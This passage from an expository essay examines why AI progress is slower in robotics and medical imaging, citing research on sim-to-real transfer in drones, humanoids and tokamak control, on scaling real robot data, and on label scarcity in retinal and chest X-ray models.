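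Humanoid robots have since learned to cross difficult ground. In *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026), a Unitree G1 crossed stepping stones, stairs, gaps and balance beams in 37 of 40 trials with no tuning after simulation. The method hasn't been tested outdoors on rough ground. *AGILE* (2026) transferred five humanoid skills to real robots, including standing up and dancing. The main problems during development were again inaccurate models of motors and contact, and policies that commanded movements too aggressive for real motors.

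### Drone racing

Drone-racing pilots steer small four-propeller aircraft through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. At the first competition for autonomous drones, in 2016, the top speed was 0.6 metres per second. By 2019 the fastest drone reached 9.2 metres per second, but the best two teams still took almost twice as long as a professional pilot.

Three years later, a drone called Swift raced three human champions. It won 5 of 9 races against the first, 4 of 7 against the second and 6 of 9 against the third (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023, *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*). Of its ten losses, four came from collisions with the opponent, four from hitting a gate and only two from being slower.

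Swift's policy first trained for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on a workstation. The drone then flew the real track for about 50 seconds while a motion-capture system recorded its exact position. The researchers used these recordings to learn two corrections to the simulator, one for errors in the simulated forces and one for errors in the drone's estimate of its own position. The policy trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator.

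Kaufmann and colleagues also compared Swift with three other controllers in simulation, including one trained with domain randomization. All of them could fly the track under ideal conditions. When the researchers added realistic aerodynamics or sensing errors, Swift still finished, but none of the others completed a lap. The comparison was partly unfair because only Swift had learned from real flights. The other controllers improved when they received the same data on sensing errors, but Swift was still the only one that finished reliably.

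A later champion drone did rely on randomization. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone from Delft University of Technology that beat three human champions in a knockout tournament in April 2025. It used a single camera and no motion capture, and it reached 100 km/h. Most of its policies were trained with physical parameters randomized by 40% or more. The most reliable policy succeeded in 88% of 43 real flights, while the drone's policies succeeded in about 90% of simulated flights.

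That close agreement is partly luck. In Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*, Guido de Croon, one of the researchers, said the policy was trained in a "stripped-down, pure physics simulator" with no simulated vision. On the real drone, separate software estimated the drone's position from camera images and passed it to the policy. Bahnam and colleagues found that simulated lap times predicted real ones well, but simulated crash rates did not predict real crash rates well, because some real crashes came from vision errors that the simulator left out.

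Human pilots can still beat AI drones. MinChan Kim narrowly won a best-of-nine final against one in January 2026, according to Business Wire's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي* reports that they were tied at four races each when the drone hit a gate in the final race and couldn't recover. Kaufmann and colleagues had identified the same weakness in Swift, which hadn't been trained to continue after a crash. The best drones are therefore about as good as the best pilots, and faster on a clear track.

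### Controlling a fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that holds a very hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. The plasma can become unstable within milliseconds. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second on TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland.

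The policy went straight from the simulator to the machine. In a test lasting about a second, its typical error in the plasma's shape was 0.75 cm, against a goal of 2 cm. Its error in the plasma current was 0.6 kiloamperes, against a goal of 5.

The simulator included delays, sensor noise and errors in the coil voltages, and it varied plasma properties that the researchers couldn't control. The researchers also ended training episodes whenever the plasma entered conditions that they knew the simulator represented badly, so the policy learned to avoid them. This works only when researchers know where the simulator is wrong and the task can be done without entering those conditions. It wouldn't work for folding a towel with a simulator that represents contact badly, because the robot has to touch the towel.

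Tokamak operators have adopted learned control more slowly than the first results might suggest, partly because conventional controllers already work. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), a follow-up on TCV, acknowledged that learned control had significant drawbacks compared with conventional controllers, and worked on improving its accuracy and shortening training for new tasks. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applied the approach to a tokamak in the United States. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reported precise shaping on TCV with a different neural controller, but left routine operation to future work.

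### What simulators leave out

The same kinds of simulator error recur across robots. Aljalbout and colleagues match each one with the failure it tends to produce.

| Source of error | What simulators commonly assume | What happens in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and friction | Objects touch at a few points, and friction follows a simple rule | A grasped object slips or becomes unstable |
| Deformation | Robots and objects are perfectly rigid | Robot parts bend, and soft objects move unexpectedly |
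| Motor lag | Motors produce the commanded torque at once | Movements become jerky, late or unstable |
| Battery sag | Full power is always available | The voltage drops, and the robot can't produce the force it needs |
| Sensor noise | Errors are random and always about the same size | Errors depend on motion, temperature or lighting, and the policy misjudges its situation |
| Communication delay | Messages arrive immediately and none go missing | The robot freezes, slows down or makes jerky emergency movements |

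Even small delays matter at high speed. A drone at 100 km/h travels 56 cm in 20 milliseconds, so if the simulator leaves out a delay that long, the real drone will respond to each command about half a metre too late.

Researchers have found ways to handle several of these errors. Kaufmann and colleagues added a battery model to Swift's simulator. In *SkyDreamer*, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) built a racing drone that estimates the highest speed its motors can still reach and changes its flight path as the battery runs down.

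Motor lag, battery sag and communication delay are properties of the robot, so researchers can measure them once and use the results for many tasks, as Hwangbo and colleagues did with their four minutes of motor data. Friction and deformation also depend on what the robot touches. A kitchen robot may handle a wet glass, a paper bag and a ripe tomato within a few minutes, and researchers can learn little about one by measuring another.

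### Carrying a glass of water

Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water instead of carrying it.

Suppose the full glass weighs 4 newtons (about 400 grams) and the coefficient of friction is 0.5. Each of the gripper's two fingers must then press with at least 4 newtons, by the formula used earlier for the paper cup. The fingers' rubber pads push back with 10 newtons for every millimetre of compression. In simulation, the policy learns to close the fingers until each pad is compressed by half a millimetre, which gives a force of 5 newtons.

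| Real conditions | Force from each finger | Force needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly as simulated | 5 newtons | 4 newtons | The glass stays in place |
| The glass is 0.4 mm narrower | 3 newtons | 4 newtons | The glass slips |
| The pads are 30% softer | 3.5 newtons | 4 newtons | The glass slips |
| The coefficient of friction is 0.35 | 5 newtons | 5.7 newtons | The glass slips |

The policy can tolerate a position error of only 0.1 mm per finger. By comparison, the Delft drone was about 30 cm wide and the gates in the Abu Dhabi race were 1.5 metres wide, which left about 60 cm on either side.

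The policy could squeeze harder. Compressing each pad by a full millimetre gives 10 newtons, which makes the grip safe in all four cases. This works for a sturdy glass but would crush the paper cup.

A gripper with force sensors could instead close until it measured 5 newtons. That would correct for a narrow glass or soft pads, but not for lower friction, unless the gripper could also detect the glass starting to slip. The simulator would then have to model touch sensors accurately, but Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators often idealize these sensors too.

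### Handling rigid and soft objects

Rigid assembly, such as putting a peg into a hole, is easier to simulate than most other handling tasks because the parts barely deform and their designers know their exact shapes. However, a tight fit leaves little room for error. Aljalbout and colleagues list assembly among the skills researchers have transferred from simulation. They also describe ways to make transfer more reliable in handling tasks generally. Moving slowly reduces the effect of delays and inaccurate forces. A fast low-level controller can also make the arm yield slightly on contact, which may let a misaligned peg slide into place instead of jamming.

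Turning an object within the hand is harder, because the fingers keep making and breaking contact and a drop ends the attempt. OpenAI's 2018 robot hand did much worse in reality than in simulation.

Two 2026 projects combined walking with handling objects. In one, *HuGo*, language models wrote the code that controlled a humanoid. The researchers took the three programs that did best in simulation on each of two tasks and ran each program 15 times on the real robot. The best program for one task succeeded 14 times and the best for the other 10 times, close to their success rates in simulation. Some of the other programs succeeded less often than in simulation, mainly because the real robot followed commands less accurately and contact behaved differently. A motion-capture system supplied the programs' observations, so the trials didn't test the robot's vision.

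*Zero-HLM* (2026) trained a humanoid model on simulated demonstrations alone. The model averaged a 43% success rate on three real-world tasks, compared with 47% for the same model trained on an equal number of real demonstrations. When the researchers moved the robot's starting point, the table or the objects, a model trained on 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 69% of trials and one trained on 100 real demonstrations in 23%. This result shows that variety that is easy to produce in simulation can outweigh some loss of realism, even when a robot has to handle objects. It doesn't show that a simulated demonstration is as good as a real one, because the simulated set was larger and covered more varied situations.

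To simulate cloth, cables or food, a simulator has to model deformation as well as contact. Six numbers describe a rigid box's position and orientation, but a simulated towel made of a 50 by 50 grid of points needs 7,500 for its shape alone. A small error in friction can change where the towel folds. Food also varies from item to item and changes shape when a robot cuts it. Goldberg calls simulation "notoriously unreliable" for manipulation and says researchers agree that making it physically accurate is a grand challenge. Lei and colleagues' towel-folding robot learned from real towels instead.

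### Accurate simulators or forgiving tasks

The gap between simulated and real results varies widely even among well-known successes.

| Skill | In simulation | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| ANYmal's average error in walking speed | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| ANYmal's top speed | 1.58 metres per second | 1.5 metres per second |
| Successful flights by the Delft drone | About 90% | 88% |
| Targets reached by OpenAI's hand, median | 50 | 13 |

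Walking and drone racing are as physical as folding towels, yet both improved quickly once researchers could train policies in simulation. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI struggles with robotics simply because robots act in the physical world. The simulator for the walking robot ANYmal ran about a thousand times faster than real time on an ordinary desktop, so the learner could practise almost as easily as a game-playing program.

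Showing that simulator accuracy explains the difference between skills is harder. People often call a simulator "accurate enough" because a policy trained in it worked, which makes the explanation circular. Hwangbo and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the accuracy of their motor models separately. On the same recorded data, the ideal motor model was wrong by an average of 3.55 newton-metres and the learned one by 0.74. Changing only the motor model determined whether the robot could walk.

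A similar measurement is possible for other skills. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the offline replay error, for which researchers send a real robot's recorded commands to the simulator and average the squared distance between the simulated and real states:

E = (1/T) Σ ‖s_sim − s_real‖²

Here *T* is the number of steps, and *s* is the state at each step. If researchers measured this error for many tasks before testing any policies, they could check whether lower error predicts better transfer. They would still have to decide how a centimetre of error in a towel's position compares with a centimetre in a drone's.

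Some tasks also tolerate simulator errors much better than others. During the Delft drone's fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds differed from the simulator's standard values by more than 30% in places, but the drone still finished. ANYmal's policies kept working for more than three months while the researchers added about 2 kg of equipment and fitted a drive with a spring three times as stiff. A walking robot can often correct a misplaced foot with its next step, but a robot that drops a glass can't recover that way. Grasping may therefore need a much better simulator than walking, and its slower progress could be due as much to the task's demands as to the simulator's quality.

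Published successes also make transfer look easier than it is, because teams are less likely to write up robots that failed. *HuGo* tested only the two tasks that fitted in its laboratory space. *AGILE* judged its transfers by demonstrations on the real robots and reported measured accuracy only between simulators. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a drone that came third in the time trial at the competition the Delft team won. It took 36.8 seconds, more than twice Delft's 16.56, and passed only 8 of 22 gates in its race against a human. In a race between four AI drones in January 2026, two hit gates almost immediately and a third spiralled off course. *On Your Own* (2025), by another drone-racing team, still lists better transfer from simulation among the field's open research questions.

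## Experiments with more real data and learned simulators

If robots improve slowly because real data is scarce, they should improve when researchers add more of it. Researchers can test this by adding different amounts of real data and checking whether larger amounts produce larger improvements.

### The first robot farms

Google began by collecting a large amount of real data for *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016). Over two months, between 6 and 14 robot arms made more than 800,000 attempts to pick up objects. AlphaGo Zero played about that many games in half a day. Google used the robots' attempts to train a network to predict from a camera image whether a movement would end in a successful grasp.

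*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) applied reinforcement learning to over 580,000 real grasp attempts and reported 96% success on unfamiliar objects. The success rate depends heavily on the test. *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (2019) cites a 76% success rate from the same work, for a test in which a robot had 30 attempts to pick 28 objects and didn't put them back. This test is probably harder because the awkward objects remain until the end. When the 2019 researchers reproduced the method on a different robot, it succeeded 70% of the time with six objects.

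Grasping is well suited to large-scale practice because a robot can often detect whether it is holding something. But a single success rate measured after half a million attempts doesn't show how much the last hundred thousand helped.

### New places and repeated demonstrations

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) varied the amount of training data and measured the effect on robot performance. People recorded demonstrations with hand-held grippers in 32 places, using different objects in each. The two tasks were pouring from a bottle into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its pad. Lin and colleagues trained separate policies on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 of the places, with up to 120 demonstrations per place.

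They tested every policy in eight new places with new objects, 80 trials in all. The testers scored each step of the task from 0 to 3 without knowing which policy was running. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the maximum. In the last two columns, the total number of demonstrations stays at about 450, regardless of how many places they come from.

| Training places | Pouring, all demonstrations | Mouse, all demonstrations | Pouring, about 450 | Mouse, about 450 |
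|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 13% | | |
| 2 | 16% | 15% | | |
| 4 | 59% | 39% | 59% | 39% |
| 8 | 63% | 56% | 64% | 57% |
| 16 | 76% | 79% | 77% | 75% |
| 32 | 88% | 92% | 77% | 85% |

Spreading the same 450 demonstrations over 32 places instead of 4 more than doubled the score on the mouse task. Adding more demonstrations in the same places helped much less. In another experiment, with 16 places and four sets of objects in each, the score on the pouring task was 78% with 800 demonstrations and 73% with 6,400.

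The effect of variety roughly follows a power law:

1 − score = β × N^(−a)

Here *N* is the number of places, and *β* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. For the mouse task, each doubling of *N* removes about 38% of the remaining shortfall. Lin and colleagues predict that a score of 99% would take 1,191 places, 37 times as many as they used. They fitted this curve to only six points and haven't tested the prediction.

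Lin and colleagues then collected 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places for two new tasks, unplugging a charger and folding a towel in half. Four people recorded them all in one afternoon. The policies succeeded in 90% and 88% of trials in new places, so for these tasks a shortage of data took little work to fix. However, the towel started flat and already partly folded, and each policy could do only one task. Lin and colleagues expect that a policy for new tasks would need data from thousands of tasks.

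A robot can also fail for lack of data from outside robotics. Besides the demonstrations, the policies relied on a vision network that had already been trained on a large collection of ordinary images. When Lin and colleagues trained a vision network of the same size from scratch on half of the pouring demonstrations, the score was 3%, compared with 90% for the pre-trained one.

### What robot companies report

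Companies have far more data than Lin and colleagues, but they often report prediction error instead of task success. Prediction error is the difference between the movement a policy chooses and the movement a person made in the same situation. It is easy to calculate because no robot has to move.

Prediction error can also be misleading. Lin and colleagues compared two ways of adapting their vision network to the pouring task. The one with the lower prediction error (0.0049 against 0.006) scored 72% on the real robot, while the other scored 90%.

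Generalist reports that the prediction error of its GEN-0 model falls with the amount of pre-training data *D* according to

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where *D_c* and *α* are constants that depend on the task. The size of *α* matters a great deal. If it were 0.1, doubling the data would reduce the error by only 7%, and halving the error would take about a thousand times as much data. The company also says that task success rose with more pre-training data in blind tests on real robots, which is more relevant evidence.

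Generalist's announcement of its next model, GEN-1, gives the clearest figures. On three tasks (servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones), a version of GEN-0 without pre-training succeeded 19% of the time on average. GEN-0 itself reached 64% and GEN-1 reached 99%.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that prediction error was still falling after eight months of pre-training. After seeing one demonstration of a new task, the resulting model succeeded 59% of the time across ten short, simple tasks. With five minutes of data per task and a little extra training, its success rate was 83%.

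Physical Intelligence quotes a customer on its website who saw better success rates and faster work with each generation of the company's models.

| Company claim | What it measures | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-0 follows a power law | Prediction error | The amount of pre-training data |
| GEN-0 beats its version without pre-training, 64% to 19% | Task success | Whether the model had pre-training |
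| GEN-1 beats GEN-0, 99% to 64% | Task success | Data, computing, algorithms and practice by reinforcement learning |
| GEN-1.5 kept improving for eight months | Prediction error | Data seen, computing, algorithms and network design |
| Physical Intelligence's newer models beat its older ones | Task success and speed | The whole model generation |

No outside group has confirmed these results, and both companies benefit if customers and investors believe that more data will make robots better. The comparison between 19% and 64% is still informative because pre-training seems to be the only difference. But it covers only no pre-training and pre-training on all the data, so it can't show how quickly the benefit levels off. It's unclear how much of the rise to 99% came from data, because Generalist changed other things too.

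### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

Simulated demonstrations can replace some of the real ones. Adam Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, trained a robot arm to push a T-shaped block to a target position. Training minimized

L = α L_real + (1 − α) L_sim

where *L_real* and *L_sim* are the errors on the two kinds of demonstration and *α* is the chance that a training example is real. With 10 real demonstrations and no simulated ones, the policy succeeded in 2 of 20 trials. The best mixture with simulated demonstrations succeeded in 14. With 50 real demonstrations, mixing raised the result from 10 to 19. With 150, the policy succeeded in all 20 trials without any simulation, so there was nothing left to gain.

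The results for mixed data are slightly inflated because the researchers tried several values of α and reported the best, but luck is unlikely to explain a jump from 2 to 14. More simulated data helped up to a limit, and only more real data raised that limit. Policies trained with no real data did much worse than those trained with a small share of it.

Other robots benefit too. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average improvement of 38% on real tasks with a robot arm and a humanoid, even when the simulation differed noticeably from reality. Each task had only 20 or 50 real demonstrations from people. The simulated demonstrations took only a little human work. For one large kitchen dataset, software cut up and rearranged 50 human demonstrations of each task to make 3,000.

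*Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026) directly tests how much simulator quality matters. A policy trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded 52% of the time, and adding about 1,500 simulated ones raised this to 86%. The researchers then varied how well the simulated data matched reality without changing the amount. Matching the simulated world to the real one added 18 percentage points on average, and matching the behavior in the demonstrations added 10. An inaccurate simulator therefore slowed this robot's progress, though even the worst-matched simulation was better than none.

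Adam Wei and colleagues found that policies did worse when the simulated images were indistinguishable from those of the target environment. The physics still differed, so the two environments required different movements, but the images no longer showed which environment the policy was in. Performance improved when the researchers labelled each example with its source. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) similarly concludes that a policy's representations of the two environments have to be similar enough for training in one to help in the other, but different enough for the policy to distinguish them.

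Simulation can also provide practice instead of demonstrations. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a policy learned by trial and error in simulation while continuing to train on real demonstrations, which kept it from drifting towards behavior that worked only in the simulator. It did better in the real world than policies trained on real demonstrations alone or on a simple mixture of real and simulated ones.

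Recordings from other kinds of robot have a more limited effect. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026) found that they helped with unfamiliar tasks and changed conditions but made no significant difference in familiar ones. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that variety mainly improves performance in new situations.

### Practice on real robots

A robot can also generate real data by practicing. Lei and colleagues' robot went from frequent failures to none with a familiar towel after about 20 hours of practice. This estimate assumes that all its attempts took as long as the later ones.

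Amin and colleagues (2026) applied practice to longer tasks with Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 model, including folding varied laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. Their method has four steps:

1. The robot attempts the task, and a person sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure.
3. A second network learns to predict how long the robot still needs to succeed, with a large penalty for failure. An action counts as good if the outcome is sufficiently better than this network expected. Human corrections always count as good.
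4. The policy trains on good and bad actions, each with its label. In use, the robot asks it only for good ones.

This lets the policy learn from failed attempts, which ordinary imitation would discard or copy. On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

For T-shirts, four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, with no human corrections. The first round raised the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly made the robots faster. Overall, successes per hour rose by 50%. In a separate test, the robot had to fold a shirt with its collar centered and facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

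Boxes took more practice, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections in each round. If every attempt lasted the full ten minutes allowed in testing, a round would take 160 robot-hours. Successes per hour fell after the first round and then doubled in the second, so more data doesn't always bring immediate improvement.

Amin and colleagues also trained a policy on the demonstrations and corrections but left out the robot's unaided attempts. This policy did worse on T-shirts and shorts than the one trained on everything, so the unaided attempts added something the human data lacked. But people still had to judge attempts, intervene and reset the scene, so the method used scarce human time as well as robot time.

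### Practice inside a learned simulator

A learned simulator, or world model, is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens next. It typically takes recent camera images and the robot's next command and predicts the next image. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the predicted image and the real one. This approach is attractive for objects that ordinary simulators represent badly, such as towels, because nobody has to write equations for how they stretch or stick.

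To test a policy, researchers give it a real starting image. The policy chooses a command, the learned simulator predicts the resulting image, and the policy responds to that image as if it came from a camera. This continues until the attempt ends, and then a person or another program judges the result.

Much of the work in robot research is testing. Lin and colleagues ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. Adam Wei and colleagues ran about 800 trials on their real robot and 40,000 in an ordinary simulator, where they could study five times as many policies as on the robot.

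A learned simulator doesn't have to predict the exact success rate to be useful for choosing between policies, but it has to put them in the right order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of policies and *d* is the difference between a policy's rank in the simulator and its rank in reality. ρ is 1 when the two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If a simulator ranks five policies correctly except for swapping the best two, ρ is still 0.9, even though a developer who trusted the simulator would choose the second-best policy.

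Developers can't assume that a simulator will rank policies correctly. Conventional simulators poorly predicted how well Akkaya and colleagues' robot hand worked and how often the Delft drone crashed. Lin and colleagues found that prediction error ranked policies perfectly in one pouring experiment but much less reliably in another. A learned simulator can predict most of an image accurately but get wrong the few pixels that show whether the gripper is holding the towel.

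Predicting further ahead is harder still, because each new prediction starts from the last predicted image instead of a real one. Suppose a learned simulator makes ten predictions a second, and each one misplaces the edge of a towel by another 0.1 mm. The table gives the error after one minute, or 600 predictions.

| How the errors combine | Error after one minute |
|---|---|
| They point in random directions and partly cancel | About 2.4 mm |
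| They all point the same way | 6 cm |
| They all point the same way, and existing error grows by 1% per prediction | About 3.9 metres |

In the last case, the simulated towel no longer bears any relation to the real one. Researchers can limit this error by starting from many different recorded moments and predicting only a few seconds from each. But a ten-minute box assembly would take 6,000 predictions, and short excerpts can't show whether a policy would complete it.

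A learned simulator also needs real data, including recordings of failures. If people rarely drop anything in the demonstrations, the simulator may predict that every grasp holds, and a policy trained in it could learn a grip that fails in reality. The developer would then have to try the policy on a real robot, record what went wrong and retrain the simulator, which requires the slow feedback that the simulator was supposed to replace.

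This circularity is mild when physics equations determine most of the simulator's behavior. A few minutes of recordings were enough for Hwangbo and colleagues' motor model and for Fey and colleagues' simulator correction. A simulator that learns everything from recordings has to learn about each kind of object and the many ways it can move.

A learned simulator can still save robot time if many policies use it. Suppose training the simulator takes 10,000 real trials, and each policy would otherwise need 100. The simulator starts to save robot time only after 100 policies, or later if developers need new recordings whenever the robot encounters unfamiliar objects.

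## Experiments with scarce medical labels

Hospitals take huge numbers of scans in ordinary care, so developers of medical AI often have plenty of images. They are more likely to be short of expert labels.

Medical labels take up specialists' time and can still be wrong or disputed. Sometimes nobody can determine the right label from the image. Doctors may need a biopsy to tell whether a lump is cancer, and years of follow-up to learn whether a patient has a heart attack. Researchers often use a substitute. Doctors generally need a three-dimensional view to diagnose diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the center of the retina, but the graders in Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning models*, looked instead for fatty deposits in flat photographs.

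### Half a million grades for one eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and doctors screen for it with photographs of the back of the eye. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, trained a neural network to find cases serious enough to refer to a specialist. Between May and December 2015, 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded 128,175 images, and each image received three to seven grades. They gave about 528,000 grades in total, an average of 9,774 per person.

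On two new sets of images, the network caught 97.5% and 96.1% of referable cases (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 93.4% and 93.9% of the others (its specificity). An earlier program had reached 93.8% sensitivity on the second set, but only 72.2% specificity. The two programs also used different methods, so the improvement can't be attributed to the labels alone.

In a second experiment, Gulshan and colleagues changed only the labels. They retrained the network on random subsets of 208 to 103,698 images. Performance stopped improving at around 60,000 images, about 17,000 of which showed referable disease. Extra grades for each training image made no difference. But when the researchers kept the network fixed and evaluated it using only one grade per image, its measured performance fell by 36%.

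Grading 60,000 images once each would take about a ninth of the grading they paid for. But they didn't test the two savings together, and the images used for measurement would still need several grades each. They thought images from new clinics might raise the plateau, much as demonstrations in new places helped Lin and colleagues' robots more than repeated demonstrations in the same places.

### Two readers who agree 80% of the time

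In one of Gulshan and colleagues' test sets, eight ophthalmologists agreed on referable images 77.7% of the time on average. All eight agreed on fewer than a fifth of these images.

Suppose two readers answer a yes-or-no question about each scan and agree 80% of the time. If each is wrong independently with the same probability *e*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.8

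This gives e ≈ 0.113, so each reader is right about 88.7% of the time. The table shows how three models would score if a developer treated the readers' answers as correct.

| Model | True accuracy | Score against reader A | Score against the majority of three other readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 88.7% | 96.5% |
| Wrong on a random 5% of scans | 95% | 84.9% | 91.8% |
| Copies reader A, mistakes included | 88.7% | 100% | 86.0% |

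Measured against reader A alone, the worst model gets the best score.

Random mistakes do less harm in training. If 11% of the labels are wrong, most scans of a given kind still have the right label, and a network can learn the pattern from enough of them. As a rule of thumb, the number of examples needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate, or about 1.7 at this error rate. Taking the majority of three grades per scan would cut that factor to about 1.2 but require three times as much grading, so a developer would do better to have readers grade new scans instead. This fits what Gulshan and colleagues found.

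Mistakes that readers share don't average out in this way. Specks of dust on a camera lens can look like microaneurysms, the tiny bulges in blood vessels that are an early sign of retinopathy, and the same specks appear across images. Krause and colleagues therefore had three retina specialists grade images separately and then discuss every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Measured against that consensus, each specialist alone had caught only 74% to 82% of moderate or worse cases, and their majority vote 88%.

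The better standard also changed a conclusion about image resolution. Krause and colleagues tested whether higher-resolution images helped their network detect mild or worse disease. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Sharper images improved the AUC by less than 1% when measured against the specialists' majority vote, but raised it from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the consensus. A developer with only the majority-vote labels might have dropped a useful improvement.

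Consensus grades are expensive, but Krause and colleagues needed few of them. They trained the network on more than 1.6 million images with ordinary grades and used 3,737 images with consensus grades to choose its settings.

### Labels from written reports

Radiologists normally write a report on each chest X-ray they read, and a program can turn the report into labels. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) did this for 224,316 X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Its program searched each report for 14 kinds of observation, using phrases that radiologists had listed, and marked each as present, absent or uncertain. The program was better at finding mentions of an observation than at recognizing doubt. Treating doubtful wording such as "possible atelectasis" (a partly collapsed lung) as a definite case instead of a definite absence raised the AUC for that finding from 0.811 to 0.858.

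On 500 test cases, the trained network did better than each of three radiologists on three of five findings, though not better than their majority vote. All three radiologists beat it on atelectasis. On the other four findings, the network did at least as well as the labels the program extracted from the test cases' reports, which suggests that many of the program's mistakes averaged out in training.

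Radiologists still had to label the images for validation and testing. Three of them each read the 200 validation cases and eight each read the 500 test cases, for 4,600 readings in total. Irvin and colleagues didn't train a second network on hand-made labels for comparison, so their experiment can't show how many hand-made labels would have worked as well as the extracted ones. All their test images came from the same hospital as the training images.

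*Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images via self-supervised learning* (Tiu, Talius and colleagues, 2022) also used no extracted labels. Its model, CheXzero, trained on 377,110 X-rays with their reports and learned to match each report to its image. To check for a disease, it compares how well an image fits a phrase such as "consolidation" with how well it fits "no consolidation". The table gives average AUCs for the five main findings on the Stanford test cases, which came from a different hospital than CheXzero's training data.

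| Model | Share of training labels used | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Best fully supervised model | 100% | 0.931 |
| Standard supervised network | 100% | 0.902 |
| CheXzero | None | 0.889 |
| MoCo-CXR, pre-trained on X-rays without reports | 100% | 0.884 |
| MoCo-CXR | 10% | 0.850 |
| MoCo-CXR | 1% | 0.802 |

CheXzero's average performance did not differ significantly from that of three radiologists. On PadChest, a dataset from another country, it beat a network trained on PadChest's own labels in three of eight categories. It did much worse on pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung, with an AUC of 0.766 against 0.873.

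The method saves labelling mainly by reusing reports that radiologists had already written. It can't be expected to recognize a disease that the reports never mention. Tiu and colleagues also needed a small labelled set to choose the model's settings and decide how high a score should count as disease.

### Pre-training on unlabelled scans

In self-supervised learning, a network trains on tasks that a program generates from unlabelled data. In *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*, Zhou, Chia and colleagues (2023) hid 75% of each image and trained their model, RETFound, to fill in the missing parts. They used everyday photographs first, then 1.6 million retinal images. Next, they trained the model on labelled images for each task and compared it with networks of the same design but different pre-training.

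With 10% of the labels, RETFound predicted heart failure and heart attacks better than the other networks did. For diabetic retinopathy, it needed 45% to 50% of the labels to match them.

In *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision*, Azizi, Culp and colleagues (2022) pre-trained networks on everyday photographs and unlabelled medical images, then measured how much labelled data they needed in new clinical settings. The six tasks included mammography and skin disease. The networks needed between 1% and 33% of the retraining data from the new setting to match a strong baseline pre-trained on 300 million labelled photographs. *Foundation models in ophthalmology*, a review, reports a 93% saving in labels for macular oedema. Azizi and colleagues add that such data takes years to acquire and days to annotate. If so, needing fewer labels helps most when it also means scanning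 fewer patients.

The pre-training images may not have to be medical. In *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior to a Retina-Specific Model?*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared RETFound with DINOv2, a general-purpose model from Meta pre-trained on 142 million everyday images. The largest DINOv2 model was better than RETFound at detecting diabetic retinopathy in all three datasets, with AUCs of 0.850 to 0.952 against 0.823 to 0.944. In one of these datasets, cutting the labels to 10% made little difference to either model. Both models did worse when tested on a different retinopathy dataset from the one they were trained on, but DINOv2 usually kept its lead.

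RETFound may not beat much older methods on some tasks. In *Detection of Disease Features on Retinal OCT Scans Using RETFound*, it did about as well as ResNet-50, an ordinary image network, at finding signs of disease in cross-sectional retinal scans. The large label savings in the original experiments therefore depend partly on the task and on the model the researchers chose for comparison.

### Synthetic images

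Developers can also generate artificial scans and mix them with real ones. The review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes generators that produce X-rays from written descriptions. Researchers use them partly to make up for a lack of rare findings. The review still calls high-quality annotated data a bottleneck.

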